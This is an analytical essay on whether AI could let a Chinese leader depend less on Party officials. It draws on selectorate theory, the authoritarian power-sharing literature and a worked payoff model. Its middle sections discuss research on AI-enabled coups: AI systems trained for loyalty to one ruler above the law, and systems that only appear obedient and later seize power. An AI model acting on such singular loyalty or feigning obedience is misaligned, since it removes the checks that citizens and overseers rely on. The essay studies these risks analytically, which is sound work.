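# Whether AI Reduces a Chinese Leader's Dependence on Party Officials

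## Why a Chinese leader needs officials

The Chinese Communist Party has ruled China since 1949. Its general secretary, Xi Jinping since 2012, is also president of the state and chairs the Central Military Commission (CMC), which commands the armed forces. A leader with these powers still relies on officials to collect taxes, write reports and run police stations, and a far smaller group of senior figures could in principle remove him. Chinese authorities are bringing artificial intelligence (AI) into administration, surveillance and analysis, which may allow a leader to do without many of these people, or may only change which people he needs.

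A Chinese leader can depend on people in two ways. *Dependence for office* means needing people because they could remove the leader. *Dependence for governing* means needing them because they gather information, run services or enforce orders. A county tax clerk has no influence on who becomes general secretary, but without such clerks Beijing gets no revenue from the county. A retired Party elder may run nothing and still have a say in the succession. Some people matter in both ways, and a technology that weakened one dependence could leave the other unchanged.

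*Autocracy With Chinese Characteristics*, a 2018 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, compares the size of China's public administration to that of a midsize country. It distinguishes a small group of leaders from the much larger group of civil servants and frontline workers who stay in one place permanently. The leaders are the Party secretary, who ranks first, the head of government, who ranks second, and a committee whose members control matters such as appointments and public security.

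### The people who could remove a leader

The best-known account of how leaders depend on others to stay in office is selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). "No leader rules alone", they wrote, in a passage that Tung and Wu quote in *What Can Comparative Authoritarianism Tell Us About China Under Xi Jinping* (2021). The theory looks at two groups rather than at labels such as democracy and monarchy. The selectorate is everyone with a formal or real say in who leads. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support a leader must keep to stay in office.

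*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2001), an earlier sketch of the theory, gives two examples. When Richard I of England died in 1199, the selectorate consisted of 197 barons and the pope. In Saddam Hussein's Iraq, every adult could vote, but Hussein depended on the Republican Guard and his own clan to stay in power, so the selectorate was very large but the winning coalition was tiny. Members of the coalition receive private goods that nobody outside it gets, such as business advantages and licence to take bribes.

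Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, argue that supporters stay loyal because a challenger can offer them generous rewards now but cannot credibly guarantee them a place later. The challenger needs their help to bring down the incumbent, but once in office can assemble a new coalition from the whole selectorate, the pool of people who could fill its places. The smaller the winning coalition is relative to the selectorate, the worse a defector's odds of keeping a place, and the stronger the *loyalty norm*, the tendency of easily replaced supporters to stay loyal. The leader can also keep these supporters with smaller rewards, because he only has to match what they could expect from defecting.

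Time in office may strengthen the effect. In the model in *Political Life Cycles* (Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), a new leader cannot tell which supporters are trustworthy, because all of them profess devotion. The leader learns this gradually, replacing people along the way. Supporters who survive several rounds can expect to remain, so they have more to lose if the leader falls and need fewer benefits to stay loyal. The paper's cross-national data show benefits declining with tenure, although the effect is small compared with the differences between political systems. By this reasoning, Xi should be able to keep his supporters with fewer benefits than in 2012, even without help from technology. This is an inference from a general model, however, and the purges of senior generals in 2026 suggest that he is still learning whom to trust.

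Selectorate theory covers how a leader depends on others to stay in office, but almost nothing about how a leader depends on others to govern. In the theory, the leader chooses a tax rate and a budget, and the goods are provided without anyone having to carry out those decisions.

### Which Chinese bodies could withhold what

The Central Committee is the obvious candidate for China's selectorate. The 2022 Party congress elected its 205 full members and 171 alternates, and under the Party's constitution the committee elects the general secretary, the Politburo and the Politburo's Standing Committee. Susan Shirk, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, calls the committee's full members the selectorate in *China in Xi's "New Era"* (2018). In *Winning Coalition Size and Economic Performance*, Hanson and Gallagher (2012) trace the theory's concept of a selectorate to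 her earlier work on China. They warn that the size of the selectorate or the winning coalition is hard to establish, even for someone who knows a country's politics well.

The prediction depends on who counts as part of the selectorate. If it is a few hundred Central Committee members, a coalition of several dozen is a sizable share of it, and a defector has reasonable odds of a place under the next leader. If it includes anyone with some chance of becoming influential, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define it, it could include most of the Party's roughly 100 million members, and a defector's odds fall almost to zero. Nobody outside the leadership knows how many people's support Xi needs to stay in power.

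It is easier to list the bodies that matter and to work out, from their powers, what each could refuse to supply.

| Body | What it does | What it could withhold | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Committee | Formally elects the top leaders | Its vote, or its assent to a successor | Office |
| Politburo | Joins senior figures from the Party, government, provinces and military | Agreement on policy and posts; the cooperation of the organisations its members run | Both |
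| Politburo Standing Committee | Seven people at the centre of decision-making | A united front; a majority against the leader could form here | Mainly office |
| CMC | Commands the armed forces and the paramilitary police | Force, against crowds or against rivals | Both |
| Provincial Party secretaries | Run the provinces; normally sit on the Central Committee | Prompt execution, accurate reports, votes | Both |
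| Central Commission for Discipline Inspection (CCDI) | Investigates and punishes the Party's own officials | Evidence against rivals; the will to open a case | Both |
| Ministry of Public Security | Runs the police | Arrests, crowd control, information about the public | Mainly governing |
| Ministry of State Security | Runs civilian intelligence and counter-espionage | Warnings of plots and foreign contacts | Both |

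Provincial officials are the largest bloc on the Central Committee. Shirk puts them at about 45 percent of the committee since 1997, counting alternates, compared with 25 percent for the central government, 18 percent for the central Party apparatus and 10 percent for the army. She thinks their share helps explain why Beijing often struggles to carry out policies that hurt provincial interests. But the committee is a clumsy check on the leader because it has no subcommittees, works in secret, and met only seven times in the five years before she wrote.

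A leader depends on the army in both ways, because the troops who enforce his orders may also decide whether he stays in office. In 1989, protests spread to more than 130 Chinese cities, and Shirk judges that Party rule survived only because the soldiers followed Deng Xiaoping's orders. Later that year, the Romanian army stopped using force against the population, and Nicolae Ceaușescu was under arrest within three days. Xi has accordingly shortened the chain of command by giving the CMC sole control of the paramilitary People's Armed Police, which it used to control jointly with the government.

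A leader can use the CCDI to make everybody else on the list easier to replace. The CCDI and the Ministry of Supervision investigated 182,000 officials in 2013, according to Brookings' *Chinese Politics in the Xi Jinping Era* (2016). By late 2017, according to Shirk, the commission had punished almost 1.4 million Party members, including two sitting members of the Politburo and more than a hundred generals and admirals. But investigators are officials too, and the leader has to rely on someone to say which of them are honest. One of the leaders Xi purged in those years was a member of the CCDI.

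### Officials who choose the person who appoints them

The top leaders appoint people to run the provinces, ministries and army. Many of those jobs carry a seat on the Central Committee, which elects the top leaders. Shirk called this loop "reciprocal accountability" in *The Political Logic of Economic Reform in China* (1993). It resembles the relationship between the pope, who names cardinals, and the cardinals, who elect the next pope. But as Shirk later pointed out, the comparison makes the Central Committee look more independent than it is. A cardinal keeps his vote until he is 80, whatever the pope thinks of him, while the top leaders can remove Central Committee members at will.

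A dispute over tax revenue, which Li and Gilli recount in *Accountability in One-party Government* (2011), shows how much power the loop gives officials. After the crackdown of 1989, conservative leaders tried to pull fiscal control back to Beijing. Provincial officials on the Central Committee, led by Ye Xuanping, the governor of Guangdong, objected at the meetings that prepared the plenums of 1989 and 1990. The leadership postponed the full session, and when the committee finally met, it kept the decentralised system. In 1991 the centre removed Ye and Guangdong's Party secretary and replaced them with two more junior and more compliant officials. In late 1993 it scrapped the fiscal arrangements Ye had defended, which the provinces had managed to preserve for only a few years.

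The same thing happened to the committee's small say in nominations. In 2007 and 2012 its members took part in straw polls before the formal vote, and many observers believe that Xi became Hu Jintao's successor because he outpolled Li Keqiang in 2007. In 2017 Xi replaced the polls with interviews. He held 57 himself, while other members of the Standing Committee interviewed 258 ministers and the CMC interviewed 32 officers. Interviews let the leader learn each official's preferences without showing the officials how many others share them. Reciprocal accountability seems to constrain a leader most during a succession or when the leaders disagree, and much less when one leader has already won.

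The economists Mario Gilli and Yuan Li turned Shirk's idea into a formal model in *A Model of Chinese Central Government* (2013). In the model, a new leader may want growth for the country or may prefer private gain. The selectorate cannot see which, so it keeps or deposes the leader based on results. The leader gives its members patronage, which they lose if they depose the leader and the successor leaves them out. The main result is that a selectorate of intermediate size restrains a leader best. Members of a very small selectorate tolerate theft because each receives a large share of the patronage and has little chance of a place under the next leader. If the selectorate is very large, the patronage is spread so thin that office is worth less to the leader, who may take a large private gain now and accept being removed for it. At an intermediate size, the members are willing to depose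 the leader, and the leader values office enough to want to avoid removal.

Selectorate theory holds that a larger selectorate makes supporters more loyal, while Gilli and Li find loyalty in a small one. The conflict is mostly about terminology, because Gilli and Li's "selectorate" corresponds to the winning coalition in the older theory. Everyone in their selectorate receives patronage, and a defector's chance of a place under the next leader equals the group's share of the whole population. In both models, a small group of replaceable insiders will tolerate a great deal.

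Li and Gilli apply the model to Chinese history. Under Mao Zedong the selectorate was too small to discipline anyone. In the 1980s Deng widened it to include younger leaders and the Central Committee, and economic reform followed. After 1989 it began to shrink, yet the leadership kept pursuing economic growth, which the two-player model does not predict. They explain this by adding citizens who may revolt. The threat works only if revolt is costly but possible, and they give North Korea as an example of a country where it is hopeless. They do not measure the selectorate, so the fit with history is suggestive at best. The model also treats the selectorate as one body that decides whether to keep or depose the leader. Real Central Committee members would first have to find one another while the CCDI monitored them, so the model probably overstates how much even a group of the right size can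 restrain a general secretary.

### Rivals, crowds and local officials

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik bases a general account of dictatorship on the difference between threats from insiders and threats from the public. He calls the first the problem of authoritarian power-sharing. A dictator rarely controls enough resources to govern alone, and the allies who supply the rest may turn on him. The second is the problem of authoritarian control, in which the regime must hold down the majority it excludes from power. No independent authority can enforce a bargain between a dictator and his allies, and they can always resort to violence to settle a quarrel.

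The first problem has ended far more dictators' careers. Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by nonconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008 and whose manner of exit was clear. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. The count leaves out leaders who died in office or retired under the rules, so it shows who usually removes dictators but gives little indication of how likely removal is. Xi also seems to think the main danger comes from insiders. Shirk cites a documentary that Party members must watch, which blames the Soviet collapse on leaders at the top and maintains that the Soviet public still supported its Communist Party.

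Svolik also distinguishes contested autocrats, whose allies can still credibly threaten rebellion, from established ones, who have taken so much power that their allies no longer can. Joseph Stalin had become an established autocrat by the time he died of a stroke. Regular meetings of a body such as the Politburo Standing Committee help keep an autocracy contested because they let allies see whether the leader is taking more than the agreed share of power. Tung and Wu argue that Xi has broken the power-sharing arrangement that Deng left behind. If Xi is by now an established autocrat, he already depends little on officials to stay in office, so AI would have to affect mainly his dependence on them for governing. Shirk's account fits this type less clearly, since she describes a leader who holds every lever of power but still cannot know "who is loyal and who is faking".

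Getting a distant county to do as Beijing asks is somewhat different from either of Svolik's problems. Economists call it the *principal-agent problem*, the difficulty of getting a subordinate who knows more than you do to report truthfully and act as you wish. A leader can have this problem even when nobody threatens his position. A mayor who inflates growth figures is probably hoping for promotion, not planning a coup.

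Beijing has controlled cadres, officials who hold posts managed by the Party's personnel system, mainly by evaluating their performance. During the reform era, the two main measures of a local cadre's success were economic growth and inward foreign investment, according to Gallagher and Hanson's *Authoritarian Survival, Resilience, and the Selectorate Theory* (2013). Officials learn from such targets what the centre wants, but they also have a motive to distort the figures and neglect whatever the centre does not measure.

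A ruler can check such reports against outside sources, such as a partly free press. Tung and Wu review research in which dictators tolerate some media freedom because reporters expose misconduct by bureaucrats that would otherwise go undetected. For this reason, China's leaders for a time allowed investigative reporting on local scandals, while censors deleted posts that might lead to collective action. Under Xi, the Party has tightened its control of the media. This lowers one risk from the public but deprives the centre of an independent view of its officials, so it relies more on internal reporting and discipline. Shirk describes the CCDI pursuing local officials who stall, and officials competing to carry out whatever scheme the leader favours. Fear of punishment can make officials obey, but it gives them no reason to report that the scheme is failing.

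### How far selectorate theory fits a one-party state

Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson doubt that selectorate theory can explain Communist governments at all. They argue that the theory implies every regime with a small winning coalition should resemble North Korea, with harsh repression and little improvement in ordinary people's lives. The theory's measures give China, Vietnam and North Korea identical scores for selectorate and coalition size, and these scores stay the same through nearly all the years covered. Yet China and Vietnam grew fast after their reforms, while North Korea stayed poor.

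One criticism of selectorate theory concerns how it treats people outside the selectorate. It counts schools, roads, a free press and free assembly as public goods, and assumes that rulers increase or reduce them all together. China's leaders have provided schools and roads while restricting the press and assembly. Between 1997 and 2001 state-owned enterprises laid off more than 30 million people, and many observers expected upheaval. In many cases the authorities paid strikers their back wages and imprisoned the organisers, and only a handful of protests ever joined workers from different workplaces. The authorities relied on state workplaces, the official union, Party cells and neighbourhood committees, but the theory cannot account for these organisations because it leaves out the officials who staff them.

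Selectorate theory also wrongly assumes that everyone in the selectorate wants the same things, so that members are interchangeable and only their number matters. Gallagher and Hanson use Deng's reforms as a counterexample. Deng hardly changed the size of the political elite, but he brought provincial leaders who stood to gain from markets into the Central Committee, and policy changed with the membership. If Xi replaced ten generals in his coalition with ten engineers, selectorate theory would treat the coalition as unchanged, even though the engineers would want different things from him and could withhold different things.

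The statistical evidence is also disputed. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the original tests suffered from omitted variable bias. They attributed the effects reported in the 2003 book to democracy rather than coalition size. Bueno de Mesquita and his colleagues conceded that they had misspecified those tests and published new ones, which they say support the theory. Gallagher and Hanson remain sceptical.

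These objections mainly weaken the claim that coalition size determines growth, public services and political freedom. They are much less damaging to the argument about defection, which requires only that a rival cannot promise supporters a place in the new coalition and that supporters have something to lose. Gallagher and Hanson themselves accept that the Party's survival fits the theory's picture of a tiny winning coalition and a large selectorate. The theory therefore remains a reasonable guide to why replaceable supporters stay loyal to a leader who needs them to stay in office, provided one also asks who they are and what they want. The leader's dependence on officials to govern has to be studied as a principal-agent problem, one organisation at a time.

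## The case that AI can replace a ruler's supporters

The fullest argument that a ruler could one day do without other people is in *AI-Enabled Coups* by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), researchers at Forethought, a group that studies the effects of advanced AI. They ask how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state. They focus mainly on democracies and worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI companies. But their reasoning starts from what dictators need, and much of it also applies to a leader who already holds power and wants to depend on fewer people.

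### From human helpers to loyal machines

Davidson and colleagues start from the fact that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers. Any of these people can refuse to cooperate, which spreads power through society. Officials sometimes reject orders they consider unethical, and soldiers often refuse to help with coups.

A ruler who controls the army still depends on other people. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Davidson gives the example of a military government in Ghana that eventually handed back power because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with it, and the country could not function well without their cooperation. A ruler also has to offer his helpers an ideology or justification they can rally behind, which limits what he can attempt openly.

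AI could remove these limits if it could do the helpers' work. Davidson and colleagues think that by 2030 AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of AI workers, each as capable as a person. They also cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and could eventually cost less than $1. A ruler with that much cheap labour might do more than replace existing officials. Governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use fully, and he could start using them selectively against his opponents.

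The argument depends on *singular loyalty*, an AI system's obedience to one person or small group above any law or institution, because cheap labour that could still refuse a ruler would not make him safer. A ruler has to earn a general's allegiance and then maintain it with posts, money or a shared cause, but he would owe nothing to an AI system that engineers had trained to obey him. People could no longer check him by refusing his orders. Even his closest allies would lose their protection, because he could later replace everyone who had helped him take power. This goes further than selectorate theory, in which a leader can shrink his winning coalition but always needs one.

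The ruler would need to automate only part of the army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such small forces can win when everyone else stays out of the fight. Davidson suggests that a plotter could succeed in a constitutional crisis if 10 percent of the country's military AI systems obeyed the plotter and the other 90 percent did nothing. By the same logic, a fairly small automated guard might protect a sitting leader, as long as his rivals did not control one of their own.

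Davidson and colleagues expect pressure to make government and military AI systems follow the law, and they do not expect these systems to be slavishly loyal by default. They say this pressure might fail because leaders want obedient systems and have legitimate authority to ask for them, and because it is hard to specify what a system should do when authorities disagree. In one of their scenarios, a military under threat from a rival rushes to buy robots that its engineers have trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. The robots later sometimes break the law by obeying the head of state, but nobody had to plan a coup when buying them.

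This route looks easier in China, although that is an inference. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, so a demand that military systems obey its chairman would look like an ordinary use of his authority. In the scenario where a president fills the government with loyal AI, the president faces a media outcry, resignations and a court case. Xi would have less to fear from the press or the courts. However, engineers might train a system to obey both the Party leadership and the general secretary, and nobody would notice a conflict until the leadership split, when it would matter most which one the system obeyed.

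### What the argument assumes

These claims are about AI that does not yet exist. Davidson and colleagues assume systems that surpass top human experts in the fields that matter for seizing power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They also assume robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual labourers. Singular loyalty also matters only if governments and armies use such systems in important roles. Rose Hadshar told Zershaaneh Qureshi in a December 2025 interview that she would not be very concerned about extreme concentration of power if AI never advanced beyond its level at the time.

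Little of the paper is about autocrats. According to a footnote, an autocratic head of state could consolidate power with the same techniques that undermine a democracy, such as replacing government employees with loyal AI, expanding what the state can do and weakening opponents. The paper mentions China as a country that might one day lead in AI and as an example of high-tech surveillance. It does not examine the Chinese Communist Party, and the safeguards it proposes are for democracies.

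The case for replacement also assumes that engineers can make AI obedient. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) disputes this, arguing that an authoritarian regime cannot motivate or punish AI agents because they have no real emotions or ethics and cannot suffer for disobeying, so "machine loyalty" would not be loyalty in the human sense. This is a good reason not to expect threats to work on software, but the case for replacement relies on training. The more serious worry is that training could fail without anyone noticing. Davidson and colleagues accept that a ruler might seize power with systems that only appeared obedient and then lose power to them. That loss would not help the officials he had already dismissed.

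*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI takes over their roles, similarly argues that AI systems do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction, again on the condition that they are "successfully controlled". A Chinese leader would find that attractive, since he now needs the CCDI to deal with officials who do these things.

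### How automation weakens bargaining power

Jean-Paul Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) that people lose influence when nobody needs their work. In his account, owners of capital have always needed other people's labour and skills. A feudal lord needed peasants to grow his food, a steward to manage the estate and a clerk to keep the accounts. During the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, European elites gave up some wealth and power partly because riots and strikes threatened their factories and their safety. They also had an interest in schools and health care, which made workers more productive.

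A ruler bargains with officials much as an employer bargains with workers over wages. A worker can demand no more than the employer would lose if he left, which depends on how good the best replacement is. If a machine can do the job almost as well for the same money, the employer loses very little when the worker refuses, so the worker's position weakens before anyone is dismissed. Likewise, an official who knows that Beijing could manage without him has less to bargain with, even if he keeps his post until retirement.

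Earlier machines mostly took over manual work, and people moved into jobs that required more thought. Carvalho doubts that people replaced by AI could make a similar move, because AI competes with them at thinking. He also describes a feedback loop in which people stop learning skills at which AI is already better, which makes them even easier to replace. If this happened in a bureaucracy, officials who had never compiled accounts or drafted a plan could not threaten to take the work back from AI.

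Carvalho calls this outcome a tail risk, meaning it is unlikely but would be catastrophic. His account is about elites who no longer need the masses, but a provincial Party secretary belongs to the elite, so applying it to Xi and his officials requires treating the leader as the employer and the officials as his workers. That comparison works well for a clerk or a statistician, whose influence comes from doing a job, but less well for a general, who can refuse to move his troops or send them against the leader.

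*Gradual Disempowerment* points out that governments that live on oil revenue need less from taxpayers and pay less attention to them. Yet these governments still spend part of the money on keeping social elites and the military loyal. Automating the economy would therefore probably not be enough to end a Chinese leader's dependence on the people around him, and he would also need to automate the use of force.

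### What four Chinese officials do

The claim that AI can replace a ruler's supporters has a strong and a moderate version, which are easy to confuse. The strong version is that officials become unnecessary, so a leader could dismiss them and still govern and stay in office. The moderate version is that officials become easier to watch and replace, although someone still has to hold each post.

Which claim is more plausible depends on the work. Some tasks are cognitive, such as reading reports and drafting plans, and others are physical, such as searching a house. A third kind depends on authority, such as voting on a committee, and counts only because a person with the right office performs it. Better AI can take over cognitive tasks, and better robots can take over physical ones. Handing over authority requires someone to change the rules and other people to accept the change. The breakdown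 below is inferred from the general duties of each post.

| Post | Cognitive tasks | Physical tasks | Matters of authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provincial Party secretary | Turning central policy into local plans; judging subordinates | Few, such as visiting the scene of a disaster | Appointing local cadres; settling disputes between departments; voting on the Central Committee |
| Statistics bureau | Designing surveys; checking returns; estimating output | Visiting farms, shops and factories | Demanding records; declaring a figure official |
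| Police command | Watching camera feeds; planning patrols; assessing threats | Arrests, searches and crowd control | Ordering detention or the use of force |
| Discipline inspector | Comparing officials' assets with their salaries; tracing payments and contacts | Searching offices; detaining and questioning suspects | Opening a case; recommending punishment |

AI could most plausibly replace officials in the statistics bureau. If tax, sales and electricity records went straight to Beijing, an AI system could estimate a county's output without relying on figures from county officials. Someone would still have to make sure the records weren't falsified. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an essay in the *Journal of Democracy*, also warns that AI shifts an autocrat's uncertainty to models and thresholds rather than removing it.

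A provincial secretary also does mostly cognitive work, but local cadres obey him because he can promote or dismiss them and because they expect Beijing to back him. On the strong view, this authority comes from the leader, who could leave the secretary's post empty and send AI-written orders to every county in his own name. This would work only if county cadres believed the leader could punish them for ignoring the orders, and he would need inspectors and police to do that.

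Discipline inspectors would find it harder to hide things from a leader whose AI could search the same bank records and property registers. He could notice that they had dropped a case against a friend of theirs, or check their accusations before acting on them. But finding evidence is only part of an inspector's job. Most of the work after that is questioning or detaining people, and which powerful person to pursue is a political decision that a leader may prefer to make himself.

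A police command is the hardest of the four to replace because it needs people on the street, and the other three depend on it. The leader could ignore a provincial secretary or a vote of the Central Committee if police and soldiers would enforce any order he gave, but no amount of automated analysis would make him safe if they might refuse. The strong claim about his dependence on officials to stay in office therefore requires machines that can use force.

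### Which of these capabilities exist in late 2026

Cognitive ability has advanced furthest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50 percent chance of success. Length is measured by the time a human expert needs for the task. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, now warns that its set of tasks cannot give reliable measurements above 16 hours. AI agents can already do much of a statistician's or financial investigator's desk work, although a leader would want a success rate above 50 percent before replacing the human.

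Davidson expected AI to become capable of strategic planning later than coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and the system can learn from the result. A plan for handling a province full of rival officials can't be checked this way, and its effects may take years to appear.

Weber's *China's AI-Powered Surveillance State* (2025) comes closest to making the replacement argument about China itself. He writes that the Party wants a surveillance system that needs little human participation, and that its leaders want to see events directly instead of through officials with their own agendas. In March 2025 the Chinese technology company Lenovo introduced a city-management system in which one AI agent coordinates others and can carry out decisions as well as suggest them. Lenovo chose Yichang and Wuyishan to try it first. People there still set the goals and approve crucial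 decisions, but Weber thinks the system may soon not need them.

Software alone can also do some coercive work. The authorities could use it to invalidate a dissident's train ticket or stop an internet-connected car from starting, and Weber imagines a self-driving car that locks its doors and takes its passenger to a police station. These methods might work well against one person who depends on a phone and a car, but they would do little against a crowd that had already gathered or soldiers in a barracks.

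Robots are much further behind. Weber predicted that they would move from supporting human officers to arresting dissidents. At the time, however, they could only identify suspicious behaviour, and police described their technology as "digital assistants, not digital deciders". The traffic robots described in AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) run on wheels and carry no guns. They warn cyclists without helmets and answer questions about parking, while traffic police monitor and dispatch them from a central platform. In August 2026 the manufacturer said there were nearly 50 of them in about eight cities and expected almost 200 by the end of the year.

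More recent machines have similar duties. *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon* (Zhang, 2026) describes a robot that patrols preset routes, warns people about traffic violations and answers the public's questions. *Robotic dog plays officer* (Zhao, 2026), published in the *Global Times*, covers a police technology fair in September where drones could take off, patrol and land by themselves, but a person remotely operated the robot that retrieved explosives. Both articles come from state media and rely on companies or exhibitors with products to promote, so they are unlikely to understate what the machines can do, yet none of these robots could replace a riot squad or a palace guard.

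These accounts also show no sign that the systems are loyal to Xi alone. Police forces and city governments use the systems Weber describes. Developers routinely train AI to follow its user's instructions, but a leader who wanted to dismiss his generals would need to know that a system would obey him when the rest of the leadership gave it different orders. He could not easily test this in advance without revealing what he was afraid of.

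The strong claim therefore describes a possible future, while the moderate claim requires little beyond what already exists. AI can search an official's records for discrepancies and compare his reports with other data. It could also summarize years of local files for his successor, so an incumbent's long experience of a province would protect him less than it used to. Someone would still have to take the job, and other people would have to run the AI. But a leader who could replace any single official quickly would have more power over each of them, even if he could never dismiss them all at once.

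## What selectorate theory predicts when fewer people are needed

Selectorate theory can be used to estimate what a leader gains when he needs fewer supporters or can replace them more easily. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) presents the theory as an indefinitely repeated game. In each period, a leader and a challenger offer rewards to the people who decide which of them holds office. A simplified version that leaves out public goods and counts only private rewards for supporters is enough to show how the size of the coalition affects the rewards a leader has to provide.

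### What a leader must pay

Let R be the state's revenue per period, W the size of the winning coalition, S the size of the selectorate, and g the payment each supporter receives per period. The discount factor d, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a supporter values a payment next period compared with the same payment now.

A loyal supporter receives g now and in every later period, which is worth g/(1 − d) today. A challenger has only one chance to win, so he offers to spend all the revenue at once, giving each of his W backers R/W. Once in office, he would keep only the W people he likes best and pay each of them g, as the old leader did. Someone who helped him take power has a W/S chance of being one of them. Defecting is therefore worth R/W + (W/S) × dg/(1 − d).

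The leader has to make loyalty worth at least as much as defection. Setting the two equal and solving for g gives the smallest payment that works:

g = (R/W) × (1 − d) / (1 − dW/S)

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model reduces to the same formula if one drops public goods and assumes that each extra unit of reward is worth as much as the last.

Suppose that R is 100, d is 0.9 and the selectorate is the 205 full members of the Central Committee. If the leader needs a bare majority, W is 103 and he pays about 18.3 in total, or 0.18 per person. If he needs only ten people, he pays about 10.5 in total, or 1.05 per person. His total spending falls, but each person he still needs gets about six times as much. The formula doesn't cover coalitions larger than 103, because in the full model a leader who needed more than about half the selectorate would concentrate on stopping a rival from assembling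 a coalition.

The leader must pay each remaining supporter more because a challenger would have fewer people to share the revenue with. The challenger could offer each of ten backers 10 units, compared with 0.97 for each of 103. Each backer's chance of a lasting place under him would fall from about one in two to one in twenty, but this only partly offsets the larger offer.

These numbers are illustrative, since the size of the real Chinese coalition is unknown and the values of R and d are arbitrary.

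How much the remaining supporters gain also depends on the model's assumptions. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith assume that the value of a reward grows with its square root, so each extra unit is worth less than the one before. Under that assumption, each of the ten would get a little over three times as much as each of the 103. Lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023) assume that a challenger cannot guarantee his backers even the first payment. A backer then expects R/S whatever the size of the coalition, so in a one-period version each of the ten would get no more than each of the 103. In all of these versions, the leader spends less in total on rewards.

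The saving also depends on the size of the selectorate. If it consists of the Party's roughly 100 million members, the total is almost exactly 10 whether the leader needs 103 people or ten. A defector has practically no chance of a lasting place, so the leader only has to match the challenger's one-off payment, and needing fewer people saves him almost nothing. If AI left only 20 people useful to any ruler, and the leader needed ten of them, the total would be 18.2. That is nearly as much as the 103 cost in the earlier example, because a defector would again have an even chance of keeping a place.

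Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point out that patient supporters cost less, because the leader's advantage over a challenger lies in what he can promise for later years. If supporters became less patient and d fell from 0.9 to 0.8, ten of them would cost 20.8, more than 103 cost when d was 0.9. People around an ageing leader may not look far ahead. *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) repeats a prediction that Xi will win a fourth term in 2027 if his health holds. He would be 79 when that term ended. *Political Succession* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2017) includes a decline in the leader's health among the shocks that can threaten his hold on office. Automating officials' work would not remove that risk.

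### Watching supporters instead of replacing them

AI might also make a defection less likely to succeed. A leader could use it to search officials' messages, travel and finances for signs of a plot. Suppose that a defection succeeds with probability p and that a defector who fails gets nothing. Defecting is then worth only p times as much as before, and the smallest payment that keeps supporters loyal becomes:

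g = (R/W) × p(1 − d) / (1 − pdW/S)

If half of all defections fail and the leader still needs 103 people, his total payments drop from 18.3 to about 6.5. In this example, watching the elite saves him more than replacing all but ten of its members would. The same is true of any system that lowers p, the probability that a defection succeeds, below about 0.71.

| Situation | W | S | p | Total paid | Paid per supporter |
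|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare majority of the Central Committee | 103 | 205 | 1 | 18.3 | 0.18 |
| Leader needs only ten people | 10 | 205 | 1 | 10.5 | 1.05 |
| Leader needs 103 but half of defections fail | 103 | 205 | 0.5 | 6.5 | 0.06 |
| Leader needs ten and half of defections fail | 10 | 205 | 0.5 | 5.1 | 0.51 |
| Leader needs ten from a pool of 20 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 18.2 | 1.82 |

The comparison overstates what AI surveillance would add, because it assumes that every defection would succeed without it. Xi already has discipline inspectors and security services looking for disloyalty. If 50 percent of defections would fail without AI and 60 percent would fail with it, the bill for 103 supporters would fall only from 6.5 to 4.9.

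Surveillance also produces errors, and *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* describes a trade-off that any predictive system faces. If the authorities set a low threshold for suspicion, they punish innocent people and create a backlash, but if they set it high, they miss real threats. In the model, false accusations make loyalty less valuable. Suppose a loyal supporter has a chance q of losing his place by mistake after each period and would face the same risk under a new leader. The term 1 − d in the formula then becomes 1 − d(1 − q). With p at 0.5 and q at 0.1, the total for 103 supporters rises from 6.5 to 12.3. If q is about 0.2, the leader pays as much as he did before he had the system.

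A smaller coalition might also be better at plotting against the leader. Among 103 people, each has a reason to let someone else risk opposing the leader, and any of them might inform on the rest. Ten people who meet every week could find it easier to agree. If defections succeeded half the time in the large group and always in the small one, cutting the coalition from 103 to ten would raise the total the leader must pay from 6.5 to 10.5.

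### Why supporters would resist a smaller coalition

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith argue that leaders always want a smaller coalition, but its members usually don't. Members who stay get more, those who are removed lose everything, and few can be sure which group they will be in. Suppose the leader plans to cut his coalition from 103 to ten and every member has the same chance of staying. Each member now receives 0.18 per period. Under the plan, he would have slightly less than a one in ten chance of receiving 1.05, for an expected payoff of about 0.10. The average member must lose because the leader is shrinking the coalition to pay less in total.

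A supporter who expects such a cut should therefore defect before it happens, so the leader has to present it as already done. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith describe how Saddam Hussein did this in July 1979. Six days after becoming president, he gathered Iraq's leading figures at the ruling Baath Party's headquarters and announced that he had discovered a plot against him, which was probably fictional. He then named 68 supposed plotters one at a time. As people realised what was happening, the accused became more reluctant to go, and armed guards had to take them out. Those still in the room cheered, and the regime later executed 22 of the 68.

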